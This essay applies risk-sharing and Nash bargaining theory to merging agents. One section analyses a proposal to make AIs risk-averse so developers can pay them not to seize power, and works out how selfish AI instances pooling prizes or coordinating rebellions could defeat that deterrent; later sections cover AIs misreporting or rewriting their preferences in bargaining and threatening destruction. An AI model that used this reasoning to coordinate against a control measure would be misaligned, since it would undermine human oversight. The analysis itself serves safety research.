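Sharing makes a coalition bolder than its boldest member only if splitting a gamble reduces the total penalty that members assign to its risk. Under some ways of judging risk, splitting does not reduce that penalty.

*Counter-monotonic Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Distortion Risk Measures* (Ghossoub, Ren and Wang, 2026) studies members who judge a gamble by a weighted average of its possible losses, with weights that can differ from the probabilities. A common example is Expected Shortfall, which banking and insurance regulators use to measure the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. A member who averages over a larger fraction of cases is less risk-averse, because the average includes some less serious outcomes.

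If all members are risk-averse in this sense, and one of them is the least risk-averse about every kind of loss, the best arrangement is for that member to take on all the risk, which gives the coalition the same risk attitude as its boldest member. Suppose one member judges gambles by the worst 20% of cases and another by the worst 40%. In the gamble to win 100 or lose 55, the worst 40% of cases are all losses of 55, so both members refuse. The coalition also refuses, however it divides the result. For example, if the members split the gamble equally, each half has half the Expected Shortfall, and the two halves add up to the original amount.

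The coalition can still be bolder than any of its members if they differ in which losses they weigh most heavily. One member may give less weight to rare disasters, and another to moderate, frequent losses. Each can then take on the losses to which it gives less weight.

Members who like risk would rather gamble against one another than insure one another. Ghossoub and colleagues show that such members prefer a lottery in which one of them takes the whole gain and the others get nothing, even if the total is certain. With no limit on how much they could lose to each other, they would want to keep raising the stakes forever, so the analysis has to rule out unlimited losses. A merger between risk-seeking AIs could therefore create gambles that did not exist before.

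### Repeating a gamble and subdividing it

People often confuse sharing a gamble with taking it many times. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Paul Samuelson recalled offering some colleagues a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He thought the law of averages would make a profit almost certain.

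Samuelson proved that accepting a hundred bets was inconsistent if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. Suppose he has agreed to two bets and the first is over. Whatever the result, he would rather refuse the second, so two bets are worse for him than one, and one is worse than none. The same reasoning rules out any larger number. A loss becomes less likely over a hundred bets, but the largest possible loss grows to $10,000.

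Samuelson argued that his colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Insurance works the same way. A company that insures twice as many ships doubles the range of its possible losses, and it reduces the risk to each of its owners only if more owners share those losses.

A gamble with equal chances of winning 100 or losing 55 shows the difference between repeating a gamble alone and sharing it. A single CARA member with a coefficient of 0.01 values one round at −4.9 and a hundred independent rounds at −493. If a hundred such members take one round each and split the total equally, they value each round at +22.2, close to its average gain of 22.5, because each member bears only a hundredth of every gamble.

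Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence of bets may be acceptable if single bets become attractive at higher levels of wealth. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that expected utility maximisers commonly accept long sequences of good bets that they would refuse one at a time. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, returned to the question for people who become less risk-averse as they get richer. These exceptions don't apply to CARA members, because if they refuse a bet at one level of wealth, they refuse it at every level.

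### Could AIs pool their way out of risk aversion?

The difference matters for a recent AI safety proposal. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the research organisation Forethought proposes that AI companies train their systems to be risk-averse in resources. If such an AI turned out to have unintended goals, its developers could pay it to cooperate, and it would prefer a modest payment to a risky attempt to seize power.

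Forethought recommends CARA, partly because a CARA agent doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Its main example is an AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 per dollar. The AI believes a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it practically unlimited resources and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. It also believes humans are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it.

CARA utility can never exceed 1, so the rebellion has an expected utility of about 0.5. A promise of x dollars has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, that is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day. If the AI thought rebellion was more likely to succeed than humans were to pay, no promised sum would be enough.

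An AI company may run thousands of instances of the same model and has to decide which of them to pay. According to Forethought, paying one is enough if every instance cares about the others' resources as much as its own, but the company must pay them all if each cares only about itself. Forethought recommends paying every instance to be safe.

There is another possibility, in which the instances are selfish but agree to share whatever they win. By the rule of summed tolerances, N instances with a coefficient of a then act like one agent with a coefficient of a/N. For 1,000 instances in Forethought's example, this gives:

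| Relationship between the instances | Coefficient | Total payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each cares equally about all | 0.01 for the group | $394 |
| Selfish, no sharing | 0.01 for each instance | $394,000 |
| Selfish, with sharing | 0.00001 for the group | $394,000 |

Selfish instances that share are far bolder as a group than instances that care about each other, because the latter already count the total as their own, so dividing it doesn't reduce the risk they see. The total payment needed rises in proportion to the number of instances, but the payment per instance stays at $394, so Forethought's advice to pay everyone also covers this case. Forethought also discusses a single AI with a coefficient of 0.000001, which would need $3.94 million. Ten thousand of the instances that need $394 each would act the same way if they pooled their prizes.

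This calculation assumes that a failed rebellion costs every instance its payment. Suppose instead that payment is certain and one instance rebels on behalf of all 1,000, again with an even chance of success. An instance acting alone would value that chance at about $69, so a payment of $70 would deter it, but the pool values the same chance at about $69,000. If failure costs all 1,000 instances their $70, the pool stands to lose $70,000 and cooperates. If only the rebel loses its pay, the pool risks just $70 and rebels. A company would probably stop paying every copy of a model that had tried to seize power, but the proposal would be safer if it made this rule explicit.

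Pooling could also combine separate attempts. Two independent rebellions with a 50% chance each will succeed at least once 75% of the time. If the winner shares a practically unlimited prize, both instances do well in all those cases, and no payment that they expect with a probability of only 51% would be as attractive. Attempts by copies of one model are unlikely to be independent, since they would probably face the same defences and make the same mistakes. Still, the company must make payment more likely than the success of at least one member of the pool, and that chance may be higher than the chance for a single instance.

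Forethought does respond to a related "many-copies" argument, that risk-averse copies facing many independent gambles might all agree to act as if they were risk-neutral because the gambles will average out. Citing Samuelson, it replies that a CARA agent that dislikes each gamble also dislikes the whole set. This is correct if each copy cares about the total, because each then faces the same combined risk as one agent that took all the gambles. It does not apply to selfish copies that divide the results, because they also divide the risk. The example of the hundred members who pooled their rounds shows that CARA agents can then gladly accept gambles they would refuse alone.

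### Members must be able to rely on the split

Sharing makes members bolder only if they expect to receive their shares. The rebel in the last example would have to hand over most of its winnings, and by then there might be nobody who could force it to.

In *Risk Sharing and Strategic Choice*, Daley and Sadowski (2025) study people who first choose their own risks and then agree how to share the results. They cite field and experimental evidence that people take more risk when they will have a chance to share it. They also note that studies in developing economies often find incomplete sharing, meaning that a household's consumption still falls when its own income does.

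An example in the *Supplement to “Risk Sharing and Strategic Choice”* (2025) shows how much reliability matters. Two farmers can grow a crop that does well in wet years or one that does well in dry years. Concentrating on one crop gives a higher yield per field but is ruinous in the wrong weather. Without sharing, each farmer divides the land equally between the crops. If they can share, each can specialise in a different crop, and both can be better off.

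But if the sharing arrangement sometimes breaks down, farmers who divide the gains in utility equally may specialise only if the advantage is large enough. Doubling the land under a crop must increase its output more than 4.7 times if the chance of breakdown is 10%, and more than eight times if it is one in three. Even then they specialise less than would be best for both, partly because a farmer with a safer harvest can bargain for a larger share.

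A merged agent could avoid much of this problem if its members wrote the sharing rule into its design and could check that it would follow the rule. But they might not need to merge. Hara and colleagues note that if members can trade reliable claims on every possible outcome, the market leads to a Pareto optimal division. Merging makes members bolder to the extent that it lets them share risks they could not share by trading.

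Reliable transfers do not help with indivisible gambles, such as one that could destroy everything the members own. For such a gamble, adding up the members' risk tolerances would greatly overstate how much risk they are willing to take.

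## Does bargaining favour the cautious or the bold?

Harsanyi's premises allow any set of weights, and members can share risks efficiently under any set, so they have to bargain over the weights or the shares of resources that go with them. Members' attitudes to risk affect how well they do in the bargaining, and the terms they reach affect how the merged agent handles risk afterwards.

### Nash's problem and his solution

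John Nash set out the standard model in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). In it, two members know every pair of utilities they could reach together, and they know the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they strike no bargain. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, stresses that an agreement needs both members' consent, so either can force the disagreement point alone. Members can also agree on lotteries, so the achievable utility pairs form a convex set.

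Nash wanted a rule that would select one pair of utilities in every such problem, and he imposed four conditions on it:

- Pareto optimality: no achievable pair is better for one member and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both members get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero point or unit of a member's utility does not change the agreement.
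- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the selected one remains, the rule still selects it.

The only rule that meets all four selects the agreement with the largest Nash product, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the members' utilities at the disagreement point. The proof for two members is short.

1. Set each member's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 at the agreement with the largest product. Scale invariance permits this.
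2. On this scale, no achievable pair adds up to more than 2. If one did, mixing a little of it into the agreement would raise the product above 1, so the agreement would not have had the largest product.
3. Add options until every pair above some floor that adds up to 2 or less is achievable. This larger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality give each member 1.
4. Take the extra options away again. The agreement is still available, so contraction independence requires the rule to select it.

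Step 2 also gives the merged agent's weights. The new scale divides each member's utility by its gain over the disagreement point, and the agreement has the highest sum of utilities on that scale. In the original units, the agreement therefore maximises a weighted sum in which each member's weight is 1 divided by its gain. Members can write this sum into the merged agent and keep the weights fixed, which is different from having the agent reapply the product rule at every decision.

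Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, applies Nash's bargaining solution to agents in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other. The agents reason alike, so each can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the others will cooperate too. He shows that, if the limits on what each agent can achieve are smooth curves, they reach a Pareto optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. Otherwise, one agent could produce slightly more for Alice and another slightly more for Bob, and both Alice and Bob would gain.

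Treutlein argues against choosing the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. In one of his examples, scaling two players' utilities to the same variance selects a compromise that gives one player a utility of −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get without a deal. He prefers to find the bargain first and derive the weights from it.

He also thinks Nash's solution is simple enough for distant agents to arrive at independently. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) give it separate support by showing that when two bargainers take turns making offers, their agreement approaches Nash's solution as they become more patient. But contraction independence is controversial, because the options removed may have given a member hope of a better deal. The main rival, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, drops this condition and gives each member the same fraction of the largest gain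 it could have hoped for.

### One third for the cautious member

Suppose a bold member and a cautious member divide one unit of resources, and both get nothing if they disagree. The bold member's utility is its share, x, and the cautious member's is the square root of its share, √(1 − x). The Nash product, x√(1 − x), is largest where 2(1 − x) = x, so the bold member gets two thirds and the cautious member one third. Two bold members would split the unit equally. Kıbrıs presents the same example as a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join.

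Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that in bargains over outcomes without risk, one bargainer does better whenever the other becomes more risk-averse. The result also holds for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives the cautious member 38% in this example.

The bold member gets more because it will run a greater risk for a slightly larger share. If the two were about to split the unit equally, the bold member would accept a 2% chance that talks break down in order to gain one more percentage point, while the cautious member would accept only a 1% chance. The bold member can therefore push harder until the split reaches two thirds to one third in its favour, where both are equally willing to take this risk.

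The effect can be extreme for an AI with CARA utility, which Forethought recommends. If such an AI has a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 per dollar and bargains with a risk-neutral agent over a million dollars, it gets about $920 under Nash's rule. This helps people who want to buy the AI's cooperation cheaply, but it would be a serious handicap if the AI negotiated with bolder AIs on behalf of humans.

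Only some kinds of caution weaken a bargainer. According to *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016), aversion to gambles that include breakdown or other bad outcomes determines how well a bargainer does under Nash's rule. A bargainer can be more risk-averse than another about everything except the very worst outcomes and still be tougher against every opponent. For example, a member with a relative risk aversion of 0.6 at shares above 5% and none below gets about 35.5% against the linear member. The square-root member, whose relative risk aversion is 0.5 throughout, gets slightly less.

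Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, question whether the classical result is about risk at all, since the division the members end up with involves no risk. In expected utility theory, the same curve describes both an agent's attitude to gambles and how quickly extra resources lose value for it. Volij and Winter separate the two using Menahem Yaari's theory, in which every extra dollar is worth the same to an agent, and agents express caution by distorting probabilities. If two such agents are risk-averse, how risk-averse they are does not affect the Nash division.

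This objection limits what we can conclude about AIs from the result. An AI that can nearly satisfy its goal with a small share of the resources will accept poor terms, but one that values resources linearly and dislikes gambles for some other reason may not.

An agent with diminishing returns can gain from a deal that leaves fewer resources for its goals. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units and values spending on her goals linearly. Bob has 5, and his returns diminish separately in Alice's region and his own. Without cooperation, each spends everything on their own goals. Under Nash's solution, Alice's goals get 11.3 units and Bob's get 3.7, half of it in each region. Bob's utility rises from 3.16 to 3.84, because the first units spent on his goals in Alice's region add more utility than the last units he was spending in his own.

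### How the bargain changes the merged agent

The bold member's larger share makes the merged agent bolder about indivisible gambles. Suppose the two members who split the unit two to one form a merged agent that uses their Nash weights, and a gamble would multiply all their resources by s without changing their shares. The weights divide each member's utility by its gain, giving s for the bold member and √s for the cautious one, so the merged agent's utility is s + √s. This is 2 without the gamble, 3.41 if their resources double, and 0 if they lose everything. The merged agent therefore stakes everything on doubling if the chance of success is above 59%, compared with 50% for the bold member alone and 71% for the cautious one.

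With weights that lead to an equal split, the merged agent would require 62%. The cautious member would need twice as much power as the bold one to get those terms under a version of Nash's rule that allows unequal bargaining power.

More generally, the merged agent's relative risk aversion for small gambles of this kind is the average of its members' relative risk aversions, weighted by their shares of the resources. This holds because, at the agreed division, one more unit adds the same amount to the weighted sum no matter which member receives it. Any tactic that gets a bold member a larger share therefore makes the merged agent bolder.

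The difference disappears if members can divide the gains and losses of each gamble. A member with linear utility would then take all the risk, so the coalition would be risk-neutral whatever terms its members agreed on, as long as that member could cover the losses.

### When caution gets better terms

The advantage can reverse when the agreement itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied bargains that may leave a member worse off than if it had refused. A more risk-averse member needs better terms before it will accept that risk.

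Suppose a joint project has an even chance of success. If it succeeds, it makes a profit of 200, and if it fails, each member loses 50. One member is risk-neutral and the other starts with 100 units. The table shows what the second member gets under Nash's rule, first if each must bear its own loss, and then if the risk-neutral member can take over the whole project in return for a fixed payment.

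| Second member's utility | Its part of the profit if each bears its own loss | Its fixed payment if the other takes all the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 25.0 |
| Square root | 107 | 24.3 |
| Logarithmic | 124 | 23.7 |

In the first case, the logarithmic member would refuse any profit below 100 because it would lose half of what it owns if the project failed, so the other member has to offer more. In the second case, the fixed payment removes the risk, and caution is again a small disadvantage. The reversal in this example therefore depends on losses that members cannot transfer.

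Caution may also help when bargainers don't know each other's preferences. Martin Osborne modelled bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. He found that a player's greater risk aversion can hurt its opponent, and that a player may want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

### Claiming to be bolder than one is

Under Nash's rule, a cautious member has a reason to hide its caution when the members divide resources. If the square-root member claims linear utility, it gets half the unit instead of a third. If the other member has falsely claimed square-root utility, the same claim gets it two thirds instead of half.

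In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) found that each bargainer does best to report the least risk-averse utility function consistent with its ranking of sure outcomes, regardless of what the other bargainer reports. With a single good to divide, both report linear utility and split the good equally.

The incentive to misreport utilities also exists with several goods and under rules other than Nash's. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two agents who can report any utility function that is not risk-seeking, and whose reports determine how several goods are divided. One possible result is the allocation they would reach by trading in a market with equal budgets. In *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, Kıbrıs (2002) extended this to any number of agents, using equilibria in which they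 all report linear utilities. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel (1998) found the same kind of result when the rule adds up utilities on a common scale, so replacing Nash's product with a sum does not remove the incentive.

These divisions can be reasonable by the agents' true preferences. But if members also use the false reports to write the merged agent's utility function, the merged agent may be risk-neutral even though every member is cautious. If two members report linear utilities and get equal weights, it would bet everything on a double-or-nothing gamble with any chance of winning above 50%. It would also be indifferent to how the members' resources are divided, so they would have to write the equal split into its design separately.

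A member may do better to report its risk attitude honestly if it expects the merged agent to face gambles later. An honest member with square-root utility gets a third of the unit, which it values at 0.58. If it lies, it gets half, which it values at 0.71. Suppose the merged agent is later offered a 55% chance of doubling everything and a 45% chance of losing it all. If the member was honest, the merged agent refuses, because it requires at least a 59% chance of doubling. If the member lied, the merged agent accepts, and the member's expected utility falls to 0.55, below the 0.58 it would have had by being honest.

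Even if the rules let members claim that they enjoy risk, they also have little reason to do so. Volij and Winter note that Nash's solution for two risk-loving agents is a coin toss for the whole prize. The solution is the same if one agent is risk-loving and the other is linear. The square-root member values that toss at only 0.5, so it would do better by telling the truth.

### Could AIs check each other's preferences?

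Dai's proposal assumed that AIs could verify the design of the agent they were building. If they could also read each other's code, an AI with an explicit utility function could not lie about it. Reading code would work less well for neural networks, which may not have a utility function written down. An AI's past behaviour would provide some evidence of its preferences, but a capable AI might have hidden them for a long time.

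Even a perfect inspection shows only what an AI wants now. An AI with square-root utility could rewrite itself to have linear utility before negotiations begin, and its claim to be bold would then be true. A commenter on *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022), by the pseudonymous Diffractor, points out that bargaining can give agents a reason to change their preferences in advance.

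But self-modification is worse for the original AI than lying, because the new AI will act on its new preferences. It would get half the unit instead of a third, and then stake that half on a 51% chance of doubling it. The original AI would value this outcome at 0.51, compared with 0.58 for bargaining honestly. It could try to avoid this loss by arranging to change back after the deal, but an inspector able to read its code could look for such an arrangement.

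The other side could also insist on using the preferences an AI had at an earlier date, if reliable records of its training exist. That would deter last-minute changes, but it would not help if the AI had modified itself before that date or if developers had trained it to be bold because they expected it to negotiate. Inspection therefore seems likely to prevent simple lies but leave some advantage to AIs that became bold early.

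### War as the disagreement point

If powerful AIs fail to reach a bargain, they may go to war. A cautious AI has more reason than a risk-neutral one to avoid that gamble, and under Nash's rule this affects the terms of a settlement.

Take two AIs with an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of all resources and leave the loser with nothing. A linear AI values this war as much as a sure 45% of the resources, and a square-root AI values it at only 22.5%. Nash's rule leads to the following settlements, with each gain measured against the sure share that the AI values as much as war:

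| Members | Shares | Gain over war, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Two bold | 50% each | 5 each |
| One bold, one cautious | 62% and 38% | 17 for the bold, 15 for the cautious |
| Two cautious | 50% each | 27.5 each |

Two cautious AIs have by far the most to gain from merging. Two bold ones gain so little that a modest amount of effort spent negotiating, or a small doubt about the other's honesty, could stop them. If AIs choose their partners freely, the first to merge may therefore be mainly cautious ones, while pairs of bold AIs stay separate.

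When a cautious AI bargains with a bold one, most of the benefit of peace comes from relieving the cautious AI of risk, yet the bold AI captures slightly more than half of the total gain. The bold AI has a much better reason to merge with a cautious rival than with another bold one.

In *Risk-Averse Bargaining in a Stochastic Optimization Context*, Gutjahr, Kovacevic and Wozabal similarly conclude that "risk aversion facilitates cooperation" between business partners who bargain over uncertain profits. In their simplest example, two players own opposite gambles, so one loses whatever the other wins, and both prefer to swap their gambles for a guaranteed payoff of zero. The players must agree before they know the result, because afterwards the winner would have no reason to share. Two AIs would likewise have to settle before either was sure of winning.

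Gutjahr and colleagues also find that when players can share profits freely and judge risks by measures similar to Expected Shortfall, they agree on how to run the project and disagree only about how to divide its value. As with CARA members who share risks, the bargain determines what each player receives but does not affect the risks they take together.

Risk-loving AIs might be unable to agree on any fixed division. An AI whose utility is the square of its share values the war described above as much as a sure 64% share, and a linear opponent would demand at least 45%, which adds up to more than 100%. Both would still prefer tossing a coin for everything to war, because it avoids the destruction, although the resulting agent would serve only the winner's goals.

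### How threats change the terms

The disagreement point depends partly on what members say they will do if talks fail. In Nash's 1953 model, bargainers first choose their threats, knowing that these will determine the disagreement point.

Suppose the bold AI in the mixed pair builds a device that will destroy most of the universe if it loses the war, leaving the winner with 40% instead of 90%. Its own prospects in a war don't change, because it already gets nothing if it loses. But the cautious AI now values war at only 10%, and its share of the settlement falls from 38% to 30%. If the cautious AI also builds the device, its share rises to 40%, close to where it started, but a breakdown in negotiations would be far more destructive.

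Diffractor criticises bargaining rules that reward threats. Under one of them, the CoCo value, a player who gains an option that its opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it. This gives players an incentive to invent worse and worse ways of hurting each other, even ones they never intend to use.

Diffractor tentatively suggests basing the disagreement point instead on what players would want to do if talks failed. Each player's fallback must be its best response to the other's, possibly with a shared source of randomness to coordinate them (a correlated equilibrium). A player then can't get better terms by making a threat that it would be hurt by carrying out. In the example above, this would exclude the device if setting it off would leave the losing AI any worse off. But an AI that had already lost everything might be indifferent to setting it off, and the rule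 would not clearly exclude its threat.

One commenter objects that an agent able to commit to a policy in advance might sensibly choose a harsh fallback, because committing to it improves the deal the agent expects to get. There are also usually many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose among them. Some equilibria favour one member over another, so the members would have to bargain over the disagreement point before using it to settle anything else.

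Treutlein shows that threats can leave a player worse off under an agreement than in an ordinary equilibrium without one. He doubts that explicit threats matter between agents who cannot communicate, but thinks they might matter indirectly if the agents reason as though they were bargaining.

When a merger has three or more members, some of them can also threaten to leave and merge separately. Treutlein finds that Nash's solution is sometimes unstable for this reason, whether or not the disagreement point includes threats. The solution compares a full merger only with complete disagreement, so it can give some members less than they could get by forming a smaller coalition.

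## What if the merged agent bargains afresh at every decision?

The members of a merger can use Nash's rule once, to settle its terms. Each member's weight is then 1 divided by its gain, and the merged agent maximises the same weighted sum from then on. But the merged agent could instead bargain again at each new decision, choosing the option with the largest Nash product. The two designs can start with the same plan and later act differently.

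The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant gave an example in 2022, when he proposed a theory of collective choice that he calls geometric rationality. Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. The following utilities, measured from the disagreement point, fit the story (the numbers are an illustration):

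| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 2 | 10 |

If California were not an option, the couple would choose Boston, where the product is 4, over Atlanta, where it is 3. While the offer is pending, the plan "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" gives Alice 2.2 and Bob 8.2 on average, a product of 18.0. With Boston as the fallback, they get 2 and 8.4, a product of 16.8. They choose Atlanta as the fallback because Bob already expects to do so well that Alice should get her way if the offer doesn't come.

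Now suppose it doesn't come. If the couple bargain afresh, they compare Atlanta with Boston and move to Boston after all. If they fixed their weights when they made the plan, Alice's weight is 1/2.2 and Bob's is 1/8.2, so Atlanta is worth 1.49 and Boston 1.15, and they go to Atlanta. Garrabrant also wants them to keep to the plan. His couple are "updateless", meaning they do what they would have agreed to before hearing the news.

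Some of Garrabrant's readers objected that Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming no adequate compensation was possible.

### Different weights for every decision

An observer who saw only one decision could not tell the two designs apart, since every Pareto optimal choice from a convex set is consistent with some set of weights. Several decisions can reveal the difference, because there may be no single set of weights that fits them all.

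Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a case in which this is costly. The members are moral theories, and a person's confidence in each theory determines its bargaining power. Jenny is equally confident in utilitarianism and in common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. The table shows the value of each combination, first for utilitarianism and then for common sense:

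| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she flips a fair coin for each under Nash's rule. The four combinations are then equally likely, and their average value is 0 on either theory. If she bargains over both decisions together, she lets two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk, which has a value of 9 on each theory.

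A coin flip about the killing fits a weighted sum only if utilitarianism has 19 times the weight of common sense, because utilitarianism gains 1 where common sense loses 19, and a coin flip about the donation fits only if the weights are reversed. With any fixed ratio of weights between these two extremes, Jenny would have chosen the good compromise even if she had made the decisions one at a time.

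Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious fault in the bargaining approach. Nobody can bargain over every decision of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping is arbitrary. A superintelligence could plan much further ahead than Jenny, but it would still face decisions that its members had not foreseen.

### Four rules and two gambles

An agent that keeps bargaining must also combine its members' utilities either before or after averaging over chance. Suppose Alice and Bob can each have a utility of 1 for certain, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. They could give up the sure thing for one of two gambles:

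- Gamble A is an even chance of 3 for Alice and 0 for Bob, or 0 for Alice and 3 for Bob.
- Gamble B is an even chance of 1.8 for each of them, or 0 for each of them.

Both members expect 1.5 from gamble A and 0.9 from gamble B, so both want A and neither wants B. Four plausible rules give these scores (own arithmetic):

| Rule | Sure thing | Gamble A | Gamble B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 2 | 3 | 1.8 | Accept A, refuse B |
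| Product of expected utilities | 1 | 2.25 | 0.81 | Accept A, refuse B |
| Expected product | 1 | 0 | 1.62 | Refuse A, accept B |
| Expected sum of logarithms | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | Refuse both |

The sum and the product of expected utilities both average each member's utility over chance before combining the results, so they depend only on each member's expected utility. Both rise whenever one member's expected utility rises and the other's does not fall, so a merged agent that maximizes either one never overrules a unanimous preference.

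The expected product multiplies the members' utilities within each outcome, then averages across outcomes. In gamble A, at least one member gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the expected product is 0. In gamble B, a win gives 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, and an even chance of that is worth 1.62, which beats a certain 1. In both cases, the merged agent chooses the option that both members like less.

Under the expected sum of logarithms, any chance of a zero is infinitely bad, and the merged agent is also very cautious about milder losses. If the bad outcome in gamble B were 0.5 for each member instead of 0, both members would expect 1.15 and want to accept, but the merged agent would still refuse.

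The differences are large for a gamble that either doubles everything or destroys it. Two members with linear utility and fixed shares of the total would each accept if the chance of doubling were above 50%, and so would a merged agent that maximizes the sum or the product of their expected utilities. If it maximizes the expected product of their utilities, it accepts at any chance above 25%, because doubling both utilities multiplies the product by four. With ten such members, it would accept at 0.1%. If it maximizes the expected sum of the logarithms of their utilities, it refuses unless doubling is certain.

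Maximizing the expected product of two utilities makes the merged agent bold because of an arbitrary choice of formula. The product and its square root rank sure outcomes in the same order, but their expected values rank gambles differently. Gamble B has an expected square root of 0.9, so a merged agent that maximizes the expected square root refuses it.

*Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) describes a theorem by the economist Marc Fleurbaey that gives a reason to choose the square root. Fleurbaey requires the merged agent to respect unanimity when there is no risk and when all members face the same gamble. The agent must also prefer one option to another if it would rank the first higher however events turned out. The only rules that meet these conditions replace each outcome with the utility level that would be just as good if every member had it, and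 then average those levels. For Nash's product with two members, that level is the square root of the product.

Even with this repair, the merged agent refuses gamble A against the wishes of both members. Such a conflict can also arise without an outcome of zero. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, a coin toss decides which member gets which of two prizes. The prizes are 9 and 81 in the first gamble, and 25 and 64 in the second. Each member expects 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. A merged agent that adds up the square roots of the members' utilities in each outcome gets 12 for the first and 13 for the second, so it chooses the second against both members' preferences.

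Some scholars want governments to behave like this. Adler and Sanchirico, whom Mongin and Pivato cite, favour judging equality by how things turn out, which typically means spending more to prevent disasters that would severely harm a few people. But it is hard to see why the members of a voluntary merger would agree to this, since each would expect a worse result by its own standards.

### Preferring a coin toss

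The product of expected utilities respects unanimity, but it can rank a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes. Suppose the merged agent chooses (3, 0), which gives Alice 3 and Bob 0, with probability q, and otherwise chooses (0, 3). Alice expects 3q and Bob expects 3(1 − q), so the product is 9q(1 − q). This is 0 if either outcome is certain and 2.25 with a fair coin. As *unpacking geometric rationality* explains, the gain comes from multiplying one member's average by the other's, so the members may do better to agree on probabilities than on a single action.

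No expected utility maximiser can have this preference, because it never prefers a mixture of two options to the better of the two. Ranking options by the product violates the independence axiom, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third one should not change their order. The merged agent ranks (3, 0) and (0, 3) equally, so it should also rank them equally after each is mixed half and half with (0, 3). But the first mixture is the fair coin toss, and the agent prefers it to the second, which is still (0, 3) and has a product of 0.

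Dai noticed that two AIs might need a merger of this kind. In his example, one AI has a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the other has the same utility function for staples. They can't both succeed, and a successor that maximised the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the other AI would refuse to merge. One reply to Dai was that the AIs could toss a coin they both trust and then build a successor that serves only the winner. That successor would be an ordinary expected utility maximiser, since the coin toss would come before the merger.

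Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, made a moral case for tossing the coin. Suppose society can give either A or B a utility of 1 and must leave the other with 0. It could choose A or toss a coin. Under Harsanyi's sum, the two policies are equally good. Diamond preferred the coin because it gives B a "fair shake".

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, worked out what such a preference implies. They assumed that if society ranks two options equally but its members disagree about them, an even chance of either is better than both. They also assumed that a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse. With a Pareto condition and continuity, these assumptions imply that society must maximise a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities.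 The Nash product of two members is such a function. The product of three is cubic and can violate the second assumption, so the theorem supports Nash's rule only for pairs.

Besides appealing to standards of rationality, Harsanyi answered in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975) that chance has already decided who is A and who is B. He thought another toss adds nothing once we account for this "great lottery of life". According to Mongin and Pivato, Grant and colleagues reply that a lottery over who one is need not follow the same axioms as a lottery over what one gets.

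Harsanyi's answer is weak when applied to a merger of AIs, because an AI that wants paperclips has no reason to care that it might have wanted staples, and it can refuse to join. But the AIs can justify tossing a coin without Diamond's idea of fairness, since they have a practical reason to toss one if neither will agree to a sure loss.

An agent that bargained afresh at every decision would also have trouble acting on the toss. Suppose the coin favours Alice. The options are still (3, 0) and (0, 3), and another toss has the highest product, so the agent would keep tossing forever. To act on the result, it would have to treat it as binding, which means no longer bargaining afresh at every decision.

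A similar problem arises in gamble A if the merged agent sees the coin before deciding whether to accept the result or fall back on the sure (1, 1). If the coin favours Alice, the agent maximises the product by giving her the 3 with a probability of 25% and otherwise choosing (1, 1). It does the same for Bob when the coin favours him. Before the toss, each member therefore expects 1.125, instead of the 1.5 they would expect if the agent committed in advance to accepting the result. Bargaining afresh makes the merged agent too cautious here by its members' own standards.

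### Coalitional agency

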